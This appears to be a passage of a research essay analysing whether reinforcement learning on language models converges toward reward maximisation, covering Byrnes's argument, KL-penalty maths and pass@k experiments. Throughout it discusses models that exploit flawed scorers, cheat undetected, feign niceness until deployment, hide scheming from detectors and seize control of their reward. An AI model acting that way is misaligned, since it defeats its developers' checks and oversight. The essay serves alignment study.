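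But the calculation assumes that treachery keeps earning more reward. A model that would betray its developers only after deployment behaves well throughout training and gets no extra reward for its intentions. The ratio gets worse only if training contains opportunities to earn reward by lying or cheating undetected. Byrnes points out that developers' early RLVR environments had bugs that allowed this, and he cites users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. He presumes developers will fix the bugs but says he doesn't know whether they can bring the exchange rate to zero. If they could, the ratio would stay where pretraining put it, and more training would not eventually produce a reward maximiser.

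Some evidence suggests that the effects of reinforcement learning spread beyond the rewarded task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. It also became more selfish in other tests, including one in which a player decides how to split money with someone else. This result fits the dilution argument, but also the view that training selects among human characters, because human text contains plenty of selfish people.

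*RL creates split personas* gives a reason to expect less spread. A model that gets away with hacking in one environment may learn both that hacking is fine in general and that it is fine in situations like this one. Training in other environments cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the conditional one. The model could then be ruthless in complicated coding tasks and ethical in conversation. Tests of its average character could look reassuring even though the behaviour the dilution argument predicts had already appeared in the settings most like its training.

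Another objection is that pushing language models hard toward a reward has tended to break them. If developers optimise strongly against a learned model of human preferences, the language model learns to produce nonsense that scores well, such as one repeated word. This makes it less capable, and therefore less dangerous. Byrnes replies that current reinforcement learning algorithms are weak outside certain settings such as chess, and that a powerful algorithm with a badly chosen reward would produce a capable agent with strange goals. The objection is also weaker for RLVR, where a program checks the answer and nonsense doesn't usually pass.

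### Byrnes's disjunction

Byrnes works mainly on what he calls brain-like AI, which nobody has invented yet. It would learn a model of the world, learn from rewards to judge how good each plan is, and choose its actions by planning. He argues that, unless someone invents new technical methods to prevent it, superintelligence will be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its ends and doesn't care who lives or dies.

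His argument begins with AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, without human help. Random actions would practically never achieve such things, so there must be some explanation of how the AI finds the actions that do. Byrnes thinks that only two explanations work in practice:

- **Consequentialism.** The AI has desires about what happens in the future, and searches for actions that will bring it about.
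- **Imitation.** The AI has learned to predict what a skilled human would do, and does that.

Byrnes argues that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness, because a consequentialist algorithm searches for whatever maximises its objective. If the objective is to make a person happy, the algorithm maximises the probability that the person is happy, which might mean drugging them by force. Similarly, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying. Byrnes cites the experience of people who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant, and who saw their agents exploit every loophole in the reward. An algorithm that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because the people it imitates mostly aren't ruthless.

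Byrnes concludes from this that superintelligent AI will be ruthless by default, whether or not it is a language model. If language models continue to draw their abilities mainly from imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and a different kind of AI will eventually reach superintelligence instead. If someone does get language models that far, it will be by modifying them to use the full power of consequentialism. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, but says it hardly matters which happens.

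This also explains why Byrnes doesn't recommend building advanced AI out of language models as the safer option. He thinks doing so is probably impossible. If it is possible, he argues in *Foom & Doom 2*, developers would probably do it by removing whatever keeps present models from being badly misaligned. Reinforcement learning would then determine much more of the behaviour and pretraining much less. In that case, his argument depends on the dilution argument being true.

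### Sharpening as a premise

The previous section used sharpening against the limit arguments. Byrnes accepts the finding but uses it to defend them. His essay claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and a footnote supports this with three papers from 2025 that play down what RLVR adds. If those papers are right, a well-behaved language model is evidence of how an imitator of humans behaves, and we can learn very little from it about how a powerful optimiser would behave. So for Byrnes, sharpening makes today's models weaker evidence against the limit argument, without weakening the argument itself.

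This inference seems right, but he only partly accepts what follows from it. If today's models are poor evidence that optimisers are safe, they are also poor evidence that optimisers are dangerous, except where someone can trace bad behaviour to the reinforcement learning. Most of the support for the claim that optimisers are ruthless then has to come from theory and from older game-playing agents.

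A commenter asked whether he would change his mind if language models were still not psychopathic once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes gave three results that would leave him confused, which he says is weaker than changing his mind:

- A company skips pretraining, uses RLVR on a network with random weights, and gets a non-psychopathic system. He would definitely be confused.
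- A company does so much RLVR that the chain of thought no longer resembles any language, and the system still isn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused.
- Papers that play down RLVR stop appearing, and researchers instead find models producing results that the base model would produce with a probability of perhaps 10^-100, however clever the sampling method. He would maybe be confused.

The second result is the most useful, because language models are already partway there. If chains of thought keep getting stranger and behaviour stays decent, both Byrnes and believers in dilution should become less confident. The third is harder to judge, because a lot depends on how sophisticated a sampling method one allows. In the earlier example of a 50-step agent, raising the probability of each choice from 1% to near certainty was enough to reach a sequence whose initial probability was 10^-100.

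### Whether Byrnes accepts the limit argument

A ruthless consequentialist could be ruthless about something other than reward, so it is not quite a reward-seeker. In *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes directly addresses a version of the limit argument in which training approaches models that explicitly pursue reward and care about nothing else. He replies that whether the argument holds depends on the training method. For brain-like AI he thinks it points to "something real and scary", but only because developers normally use rewards that depend on outward behaviour. Such rewards can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught. He believes that the human brain uses another kind of reward to build in compassion, and that a similar solution for AI probably exists, though nobody has found it.

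Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about things besides consequences. For example, a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend may use all their intelligence to be one, without searching for loopholes in a rule. So he thinks powerful AI doesn't have to be a pure maximiser, but that developers don't know how to build any other kind.

Turner argues that a system need not come to want the reward that trained it. His argument is strongest when training stops before deployment, because whatever goals the system has by then are fixed. But Byrnes's brain-like AI would keep learning while in use, so the reward function would correct it each time its goals led it away from reward. Byrnes allows exceptions for actions that can't be undone, such as permanently editing the reward function, and for agents that deliberately avoid an experience, as people avoid addictive drugs. Turner's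 robot is an example of the second, because it leaves the reward button alone. These exceptions aren't very reassuring, because people fear an agent that takes an irreversible step toward its own goals.

### The sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to defend the claim that imitation can't go far beyond human knowledge. This claim might seem the weakest step in the disjunction, since people once had no writing and invented it. In the thought experiment, millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world inside and left for the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes asks whether the models would make progress comparable to what humanity achieved between 30,000 BC and today without training data from outside.

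He first considers models that keep their weights fixed and store their discoveries as text in an enormous context window (the text a model can take into account at once). He thinks this would fail because language models do badly with large sets of interrelated ideas that were absent from their training. For example, a model trained before linear algebra existed would have to reason about matrices, bases, rank, eigenvectors and dual spaces purely from notes.

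So the models would have to update their weights as they learned, and something would have to decide which new ideas to train on. Byrnes argues that if the models keep whatever seems right to them, they will train on their own mistakes, become more confident in them, and build further mistakes on them. Staying on course for centuries would require selecting ideas using some ground truth, which he says amounts to an objective function. If each century inside the box added as much training data as the original pretraining, human text would make up 1% of the total after 99 centuries. Eventually, nearly everything in the models would come from the selection process, and their niceness would be gone.

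The first half of this argument is persuasive, since a process that runs for centuries without checking itself against anything would probably go wrong. The step from ground truth to ruthlessness is less secure. A proof checker supplies ground truth about mathematics, and selecting ideas that pass the check selects for true theorems, not for agents that want to control the world. Byrnes could answer that making discoveries also requires choosing what to work on and which methods to try, and that learning to predict the world doesn't settle those choices. He does say that prediction can update an agent's beliefs but not its aims. This shows that the models in the box need some feedback on their choices, but not that the feedback must remove every other aim they have.

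The share of the data is also an imperfect measure of influence. Almost everything people know and think has changed since 30,000 BC, yet we still love our children. Byrnes would say this is because evolution fixed our social instincts in the brain's reward function, where learning couldn't dilute them, while a language model's kindness is only a pattern in its weights. This difference is real, and it is the main reason to take dilution seriously.

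### The rising share of reinforcement learning

One commenter noted that developers devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, so papers from 2025 may not describe later models. This challenges the argument's premise that language models get their abilities from imitation. Byrnes answered a similar point by saying that developers could use far more computing power for RLVR than for pretraining without making the effects of pretraining irrelevant. A verdict of right or wrong on a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one bit of information, while pretraining gives feedback on every token.

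The reply shows that the objection can't rest on spending alone, but only new experiments could show whether the 2025 results still hold. If they don't, his conclusion would still stand, because the other half of the disjunction covers language models that go beyond imitation. But he would lose his reason for setting today's models aside. If reinforcement learning already supplies much of their ability and they remain reasonably decent, that is evidence against the claim that such training makes systems ruthless.

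### Humans as a counterexample

One objection to the step from consequentialism to ruthlessness is that humans plan, pursue goals and have built a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees about humans, but answers that evolution specifically selected for our social instincts and that no one knows how to write the equivalent for an AI. He calls the human example highly suggestive but not airtight, since people might need to grow up with a human body in a human community to become nice.

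This reply is enough to defend the words "by default", but in it he concedes that the two things can go together, and a commenter pressed him on how hard it is to get both. Evolution didn't select directly for kindness, but people who seemed like trustworthy allies did better, and because this was hard to fake for a lifetime, many people became trustworthy. Developers could apply the same pressure by having equally capable AIs judge a model's conduct. They would also have advantages our ancestors lacked, such as seeing everything the model does and partly reading its internal states.

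Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works. If being a loving parent is the best way to have many grandchildren, someone who cares only about having many grandchildren can notice this and act like a loving parent. He thinks evolution produced sincere love because it had no way to build in such an abstract goal, and because humans don't plan well enough to be good at pure ruthlessness. Neither limit would apply to a superintelligence. The commenter thought that keeping up a pretence takes a lot of effort. Byrnes disagreed, since people easily switch between discussing a television plot and discussing its actors without confusing the two. He added that if developers could read a model's mind and found it scheming, retraining from scratch would give the same result, and training against the detector would teach the model to hide its thoughts.

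The copying argument is a strong objection to the hope that selection will favour sincerity once agents are clever enough, but it proves only that ruthless agents can do as well as sincere ones. Byrnes says that selection would be "at best" neutral and would more likely favour the schemers. If it were neutral, training would preserve whatever mixture of ruthless and sincere agents it began with. That would be bad for brain-like AI, which never had any human kindness to preserve, but a language model's mixture comes from human text, and sharpening would keep it favourable. The argument therefore applies much better to the AI that Byrnes expects than to the AI that developers have.

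### Keeping human aims while growing more capable

The remaining objection is that a system that began by imitating people might keep human-like aims as it became more capable. It might even invent things by imitating people who do. Byrnes says that language models imitate a person at a given moment much better than they imitate a person learning. They can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, but they haven't learned the process that took him from one to the other. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions, but still couldn't invent a new field by itself. A commenter fairly pointed out that this is a failure of present models to imitate learning and doesn't show that imitation itself has a limit. Better imitators might also copy the way people learn, including their social instincts.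 Byrnes doubts that this would generalise to topics missing from the training data, but that is a prediction about what future training can do.

Another commenter objected to the dilution step, saying developers would more likely than not keep AIs nice by continuing to train their character while they learn, so that character training never becomes a negligible share of the total. Byrnes replied that such training depends on pretraining. Training a model to declare that it will be honest works because, in human text, honest behaviour tends to follow such declarations. If everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. As the weights move away from what the model learned from human text, the connection between the words and the behaviour could break. Developers could instead have a separate AI with fixed weights judge the model's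 character, but strong training against a fixed judge teaches a model to fool it, and weak training would eventually fail to correct the model.

This is the best of his replies, and it counts against relying on today's character training indefinitely. It is less decisive against the general idea, because developers choose the training data and could keep mixing in human text to preserve the connection, or replace the judge as the model improves. Byrnes complains that optimists about language models assume someone will solve open-ended learning, without saying how or what the models would learn from. The complaint is fair, but he admits that the whole discussion concerns a vague, hypothetical system that he doesn't believe is possible. Since nobody has described how that system would be trained, we can't yet tell whether its training would leave room for human aims.

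## What reweighting converges to, and whether training gets there

Sharpening may undermine the reward-maximiser model or only delay the outcome that model predicts, depending partly on where reweighting would end if it continued indefinitely. For an idealised model trained with a KL penalty, the end point can be calculated exactly, and it is a reward-maximising policy. It is much less clear that real training gets there, because the relevant theorems describe models far simpler than a language model and the answer varies with the training method.

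### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of giving response y. The KL divergence of a trained model π from the base model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that are rare under the base model. Training with a KL penalty of strength β maximises

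$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities must sum to one, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

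Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. So each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. If β is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response about 2.7 times more likely relative to the others. If β is 0.01, the same 0.1 makes it about 22,000 times more likely.

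Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence and the trained model is the posterior. They conclude that reinforcement learning isn't a good formal framework for thinking about fine-tuned language models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the same reading to alignment, where the strength of the penalty determines the size of the update. Strong enough evidence can move a posterior very far from its prior, so this reading doesn't by itself show that sharpening undercuts the limit arguments, even though an updated predictor of text sounds much tamer than an optimiser.

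To see how far, compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If y₁ earns more than y₂, this ratio goes to infinity as β falls to zero, however rare y₁ was in the base model. If they earn the same, the exponential is always 1, so the ratio stays the same as in the base model. In the limit, the optimum is the base model conditioned on earning the top reward. You would get the same distribution by sampling from the base model and keeping only the top-scoring responses. When only one output has the highest reward, it gets all the probability, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives for image generators.

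Sharpening therefore has its own argmax, which lies inside the argmax of J. In this idealisation, training both reweights the base model and approaches a reward maximiser. The limit also removes the distinction between sharpening and expansion, because we can condition on top reward even if the base model would earn it only once in 10^100 attempts.

The formula concerns behaviour only on the training prompts. It doesn't determine what the model does elsewhere, or whether it has any motive involving reward.

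### Raising probabilities to a power

Some researchers use "sharpening" for a different operation, which raises every base probability to a power s greater than 1 and rescales:

$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)^s}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')^s}$$

If one response is twice as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the power of 4 makes it 16 times as likely. As s grows, all the probability goes to the base model's most likely response. Reward appears nowhere in the formula, so this limit does not tend to maximise it. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model's most likely response is often poor.

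*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) cites work by Karan and Du in which sampling from a base model sharpened in this way matched or beat reinforcement learning. If the likeliest answers to a set of problems are usually correct, sharpening and reinforcement learning will give similar results on those problems. The results should differ where the highest-scoring response is rare, which is the case that matters for the limit arguments.

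### A rare exploit with the highest score

Suppose a base model's responses to a task come in three kinds. Most are ordinary work, some are excellent, and one in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer. The exploit gets a perfect score and excellent work gets slightly less. Applying the formula to these invented numbers gives:

| Kind of response | Reward | Base model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
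| Ordinary work | 0.5 | 90% | 14% | about 0% |
| Excellent work | 0.9 | 9.99% | 86% | 4% |
| Scorer exploit | 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 96% |

At β = 0.1, for example, the weights before rescaling are 0.9 × e⁵ ≈ 134 for ordinary work, 0.0999 × e⁹ ≈ 810 for excellent work and 0.0001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 for the exploit.

With the stronger penalty, the result looks like what optimists about sharpening describe. The model mostly does the best kind of work it could already do, and cheats about once in 430 responses. With the weaker penalty, it mostly cheats. The exploit becomes more common than excellent work when β falls to about 0.0145. Average reward doesn't show this change, because it rises smoothly from 0.54 in the base model to 0.84 with the stronger penalty and nearly 1 with the weaker one. So good behaviour under moderate optimisation is weak evidence about behaviour under strong optimisation, even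 when training only reweights.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* has a general version of this calculation. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers a top-scoring strategy with base probability p that beats every other strategy by at least Δ in reward. The strategy is certain to get a share of at least 1 − ε when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}{p\,\varepsilon}$$

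In our example, the exploit gets at least 99% of the probability once β is below about 0.0072. If it had started at one in a trillion instead of one in 10,000, β would have to fall to about 0.0031. Making the exploit a hundred million times rarer lowers the required β by a factor of only 2.3, because the required β depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. The same effect appeared in the earlier calculation about treacherous niceness, where a much safer starting point produced only a modest delay.

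### Pass/fail rewards

RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. An honest solution and a successful exploit then both score 1, so in the limit their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the base model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model and shows that it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence of all distributions whose outputs always pass.

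If the base model solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and exploits the checker 0.01% of the time, exploits will make up about 0.03% of the filtered model's responses, and more optimisation won't raise this. If instead the problem is harder and the checker weaker, so that honest solutions appear 0.1% of the time and exploits 1%, exploits will make up about 91%. The limit is a reward-maximising policy in both cases, but only the second resembles the one people worry about. The danger depends on how common exploits are relative to honest successes in the base model, so it should be greatest on problems too hard for the model to solve honestly.

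This is more reassuring than the earlier example of coding tests, in which cheating took over after seven rounds. In that example, 49% of the base model's attempts were honest and passed, while 1.8% cheated and passed. Keeping only the passing attempts would leave cheating at about 3.5%. The results differ because the filtered model produces only the honest attempts that pass, whereas the model in the earlier example could change how often it attempted honest work but not how good those attempts were. For that kind of model, the average reward is 0.5 for honest work and 0.9 for cheating, so the two no longer tie. Applying the formula to these two strategies instead of to individual responses gives cheating a share of about 53% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05.

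Whether pass/fail training preserves the base ratio depends on whether the model can learn to succeed honestly. Training favours cheating as long as honest attempts fail more often, and this pressure disappears once they succeed as often as cheating does.

The base ratio also depends on the KL penalty. Without one, as Dymetman points out, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores the same as one that spreads its probability over every correct answer. A model that always exploits the checker also scores the same, so which of these models training produces depends on the details of training. Some developers have dropped the penalty, arguing that it is unnecessarily conservative for models that reason at length. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a given KL divergence. A training run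 that stops early has an implicit β, which may not be small.

Even with a KL penalty, a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible responses, of which three pass. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the three passing responses in their base proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. His figures imply that the second policy is better once the penalty weight β falls below about 0.06. When the network has to trade variety against reliability, a weak penalty favours reliability, and the model tends to collapse onto a few responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the expected-reward objective itself and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it.

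It could be easier to train a network to reliably use one exploit that works on every problem than to reliably find a different honest solution to each. If so, the collapse would favour the exploit more than the base ratio predicts. This is a guess, since Dymetman's argument is about correct answers in general and doesn't address cheating.

### How much a KL penalty rules out

When we use a KL penalty, we hope that the behaviour we fear most is too improbable under the base model for any reasonable amount of training to reach. Shifting all of a model's probability onto behaviour with base probability p requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p). A total limit of 10 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) therefore allows this shift for anything the base model does more than about once in 22,000 times. A plan to seize control of the reward with a base probability of 10^-100 would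 require 230 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that we can't count on such small probabilities when the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Their imitator is shown the actions of trusted humans for a while and then predicts what they would do next. It uses Solomonoff induction, which gives every computer program that could generate predictions a prior weight of 2^-L, where L is the program's length in bits. A reinforcement learning agent then acts in the humans' place, with a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator over its whole lifetime.

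The theorem concerns what happens after an event that has never occurred before. At that point there is a policy that gets nearly the maximum achievable utility, and whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most about

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

up to a constant factor for units. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's utility function (here, the sum of its rewards) and E is the unprecedented event. The third term is the length of a program for one number, the target utility v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of code for searching through policies and applying Bayes' rule.

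The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the humans well. There is a slightly longer program that makes identical predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that they will follow a policy with near-maximal utility.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^-Δ times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs predict exactly the same things, so no amount of data about the humans can change their relative weight.
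4. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give a probability of at least about 2^-Δ to the humans suddenly behaving like reward maximisers. The agent can behave that way at a one-off cost of about Δ.

The one-off penalty makes a big difference over long tasks. The earlier agent's sequence of 50 best choices had a base probability of 10^-100, so its penalty was 230 nats. Suppose the base model also assigns a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that this person always picks the best option from now on. The penalty for the same sequence is then at most about 21 nats, and the same limit applies to a sequence of 5,000 steps.

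More training data hardly helps. As the imitator sees more data, the simplest event it hasn't seen becomes more complex, which raises K(E). But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The theorem proves that a policy with high utility and a low penalty exists. To conclude that this leads to catastrophe, we also have to assume that the agent can find the policy and carry it out, and that near-maximal reward requires something terrible, such as taking control of the reward from humans. The paper calls this a fairly plausible setting but doesn't prove it.

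The imitator is also very unlike a neural network. As in the argument for inner search, the extra program in the proof is short but not fast, because it searches through possible policies, which would take an absurd amount of computation. A real network may therefore give such behaviour much less than 2^-Δ, or too little for training to find. The paper acknowledges that its imitator is unrealistic, but it describes Solomonoff induction as extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argues that a failure there should worry us about systems that approximate it more closely.

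They also tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher, the unmodified base model played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After that, staying silent added little because the base model readily continued the pattern. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching about 89% of the time.

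Real teachers presumably answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence in fewer than one conversation in 22,000. Yet the agent did this fairly often within a KL budget of 10 nats, so the base model must have made it more likely than it is among real teachers. This is good evidence that a small KL budget can allow a lasting change toward simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. But silence is simple whether or not it earns reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether a real base model gives much probability to behaviour just because it would maximise reward. The authors say they haven't verified this step.

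The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, a KL penalty toward this imitator is at least as strict as one toward the humans it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### The cost of finding rare answers

So far the argument has assumed that training reaches the optimum. With a sampled reward, it can only reinforce responses that turn up. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu worked out the cost for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns, on top of frozen features, and each problem has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can make the trained model fail at most a fraction ε of the time, using about

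$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checks of the reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the features separate each correct token from the incorrect ones. An answer that the base model gives once in a thousand tries is cheap to reinforce. One that it gives once in a trillion tries costs a billion times more.

On problems beyond the base model's support, which the paper defines as those where the model does little better than guessing tokens at random, the training needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. It can reach about k^N, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the number of tokens in the answer. In one of the paper's simulations, k was 32 and N was 128, so k^N was roughly 10^193. The base model gave the correct answer with probability below 10^-12 on 4 of 32 clusters of problems. After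 4,000 training steps with 1,024 problems each, the trained model's success rate on those four clusters was still essentially zero, while many of the others had improved.

They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with the same base model and the same rewards could do better in the worst case. In that case, solving the accessible problems doesn't help enough with the inaccessible ones. It may help more with real problems, and experiments with curricula are the way to test this.

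The barrier mostly goes away if the model gets a reward for each correct step. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. A fully correct answer appears once in 10^20 attempts, so a reward for the final answer alone is useless. If a checker approves each correct step, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in total. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that such process rewards reduce the worst-case number of tries from roughly k^N to roughly N × k. In their simulation, that would be about 4,000 instead of 10^193. Process rewards also raised the simulated model's success rate on the four clusters where outcome rewards had failed.

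But their process reward is unusually informative, because it shows whether everything the model has written so far matches the beginning of the one correct answer. A formal proof checker can show whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof. Someone who could supply perfect process rewards for a hard problem would often already know how to solve it. Long tasks with real milestones, such as writing a program that passes one test after another, probably fall in between.

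The barrier protects us from some kinds of reward-maximising behaviour much more than others. Training on outcomes would struggle to find a long and original plan to overpower the developers that earns no reward until it succeeds, but it wouldn't struggle to find a short exploit that makes a test exit early. Training could also build up a harmful plan piece by piece if the steps earn reward along the way, because gaining access or resources helps with ordinary tasks.

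### Losing good responses while reward rises

Ordinary training can make the best response hard to find, even when it was easy to find at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with coverage, the expected number of samples needed to see a top-scoring response. They prove that plain policy gradient can start with a coverage of 6 or less and make it exponentially larger, which they call coverage collapse, even while the average reward rises at every step.

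An invented example shows how a response with the highest reward can become less likely. Suppose a model gives a poor response (reward 0) 20% of the time, a good one (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and the best one (reward 1) 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. In the simplest such model, each response has a score θ, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ). The average policy-gradient update changes each score by

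$$\Delta\theta_y = \eta\,\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where r̄ is the average reward and η is the step size. The best response has the larger advantage, 0.27 against 0.17 for the good one. But the update also multiplies by how often each response already occurs, so with η = 1 the good response's score rises by 0.119 and the best one's by only 0.027. After the update, the good response has about 74.1% of the probability and the best has 9.7%. The average reward has gone up to about 0.76, and the best response has become rarer.

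In the theorem's example, this process continues until the best response has almost no probability. Training then spends exponentially many steps on a plateau before it recovers. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause. Sampling a few responses from the base model and keeping the best one would be enough to find an optimal response. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because it has to be weak to allow near-optimal reward, and a penalty that weak doesn't counteract the collapse until most of it has happened.

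Huang and colleagues propose to keep the penalty fairly strong but to reset the reference model repeatedly to the latest version of the trained model. Each stage then makes a small improvement close to where it started. If every stage reached its optimum exactly, the model after t stages would be

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the KL-penalised optimum again, but with β/t in place of β. The shortfall from the maximum reward would be at most β log(C)/t, where C is the base model's coverage. They prove that approximate solutions at each stage achieve nearly the same rate if the errors are small enough.

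Resetting the reference affects the three kinds of work in the same way as weakening the penalty. After one stage at β = 0.1, the exploit's share is 0.2%. After five such stages it is about 13%, after seven the exploit is more common than excellent work, and after ten its share is 96%, even though each stage uses a penalty that looked safe on its own. So when a developer reports a strong KL penalty, we still know little about how far the final model can drift unless we also know how often the reference was reset.

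Coverage collapse could accidentally protect against exploits. In the same example, once excellent work becomes common, plain policy gradient tends to squeeze out the exploit, even though the exploit scores higher. But coverage collapse also squeezes out rare correct solutions, so developers have a strong reason to fix it. The fix applies equally to brilliant proofs and to responses that exploit a flaw in the checker, because both are rare and earn high reward. Huang and colleagues note that the published procedures for DeepSeek's and Kimi's models already include reference resets of some kind.

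The full convergence results assume a model that learns only a linear function of frozen features, and rewards that are linear in the same features. They also treat each response as a single choice, so they don't cover tasks in which an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. The collapse theorem shows that plain policy gradient fails badly in some cases, not that it usually does. The authors expect the problem to persist in practice because their example is so simple.

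### What remains of "undercuts" and "delays"

These results show that reweighting approaches a reward maximiser if it continues, so the "undercuts" position can't rest on the claim that training only reweights the base model. It has to rely on training stopping short. The best reason to expect this is that some behaviour is too rare for training ever to sample, and that reason is much stronger for long, unfamiliar plans than for short exploits.

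The "delays" position is right about what reweighting converges to but tends to understate how much the delay varies. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the number of training stages grows with the logarithm of a top-scoring response's initial rarity, so a response that starts at one in a trillion needs about three times as many stages as one that starts at one in 10,000. But the bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the rarity, so it is a hundred million times larger. The compounding in toy calculations, whether reassuringly slow or alarmingly fast, begins only once a behaviour shows up in the samples. The wait for it to show up could be longer than any training run, unless process rewards, easier tasks or generalisation from other behaviour make the first successes more common.

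In some cases, too, more optimisation never produces the feared result. With pass/fail rewards, a KL penalty and a model that can learn to solve its problems honestly, the end point is a policy that earns every available reward and almost never cheats. How common these cases are depends on how the base model's rare honest successes compare with its rare exploits, and on whether training can make either reliable.

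## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Whether training brings a model close to being a reward maximiser depends partly on whether it can produce behaviour that the model almost never shows before training. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. Many of these experiments begin with a model that has already had some fine-tuning, so the starting model is not always strictly a base model.

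### Starting models that catch up

Most later papers respond to an experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which Yang Yue and colleagues published in April 2025. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

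The group also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training. These are its scores on the training problems:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

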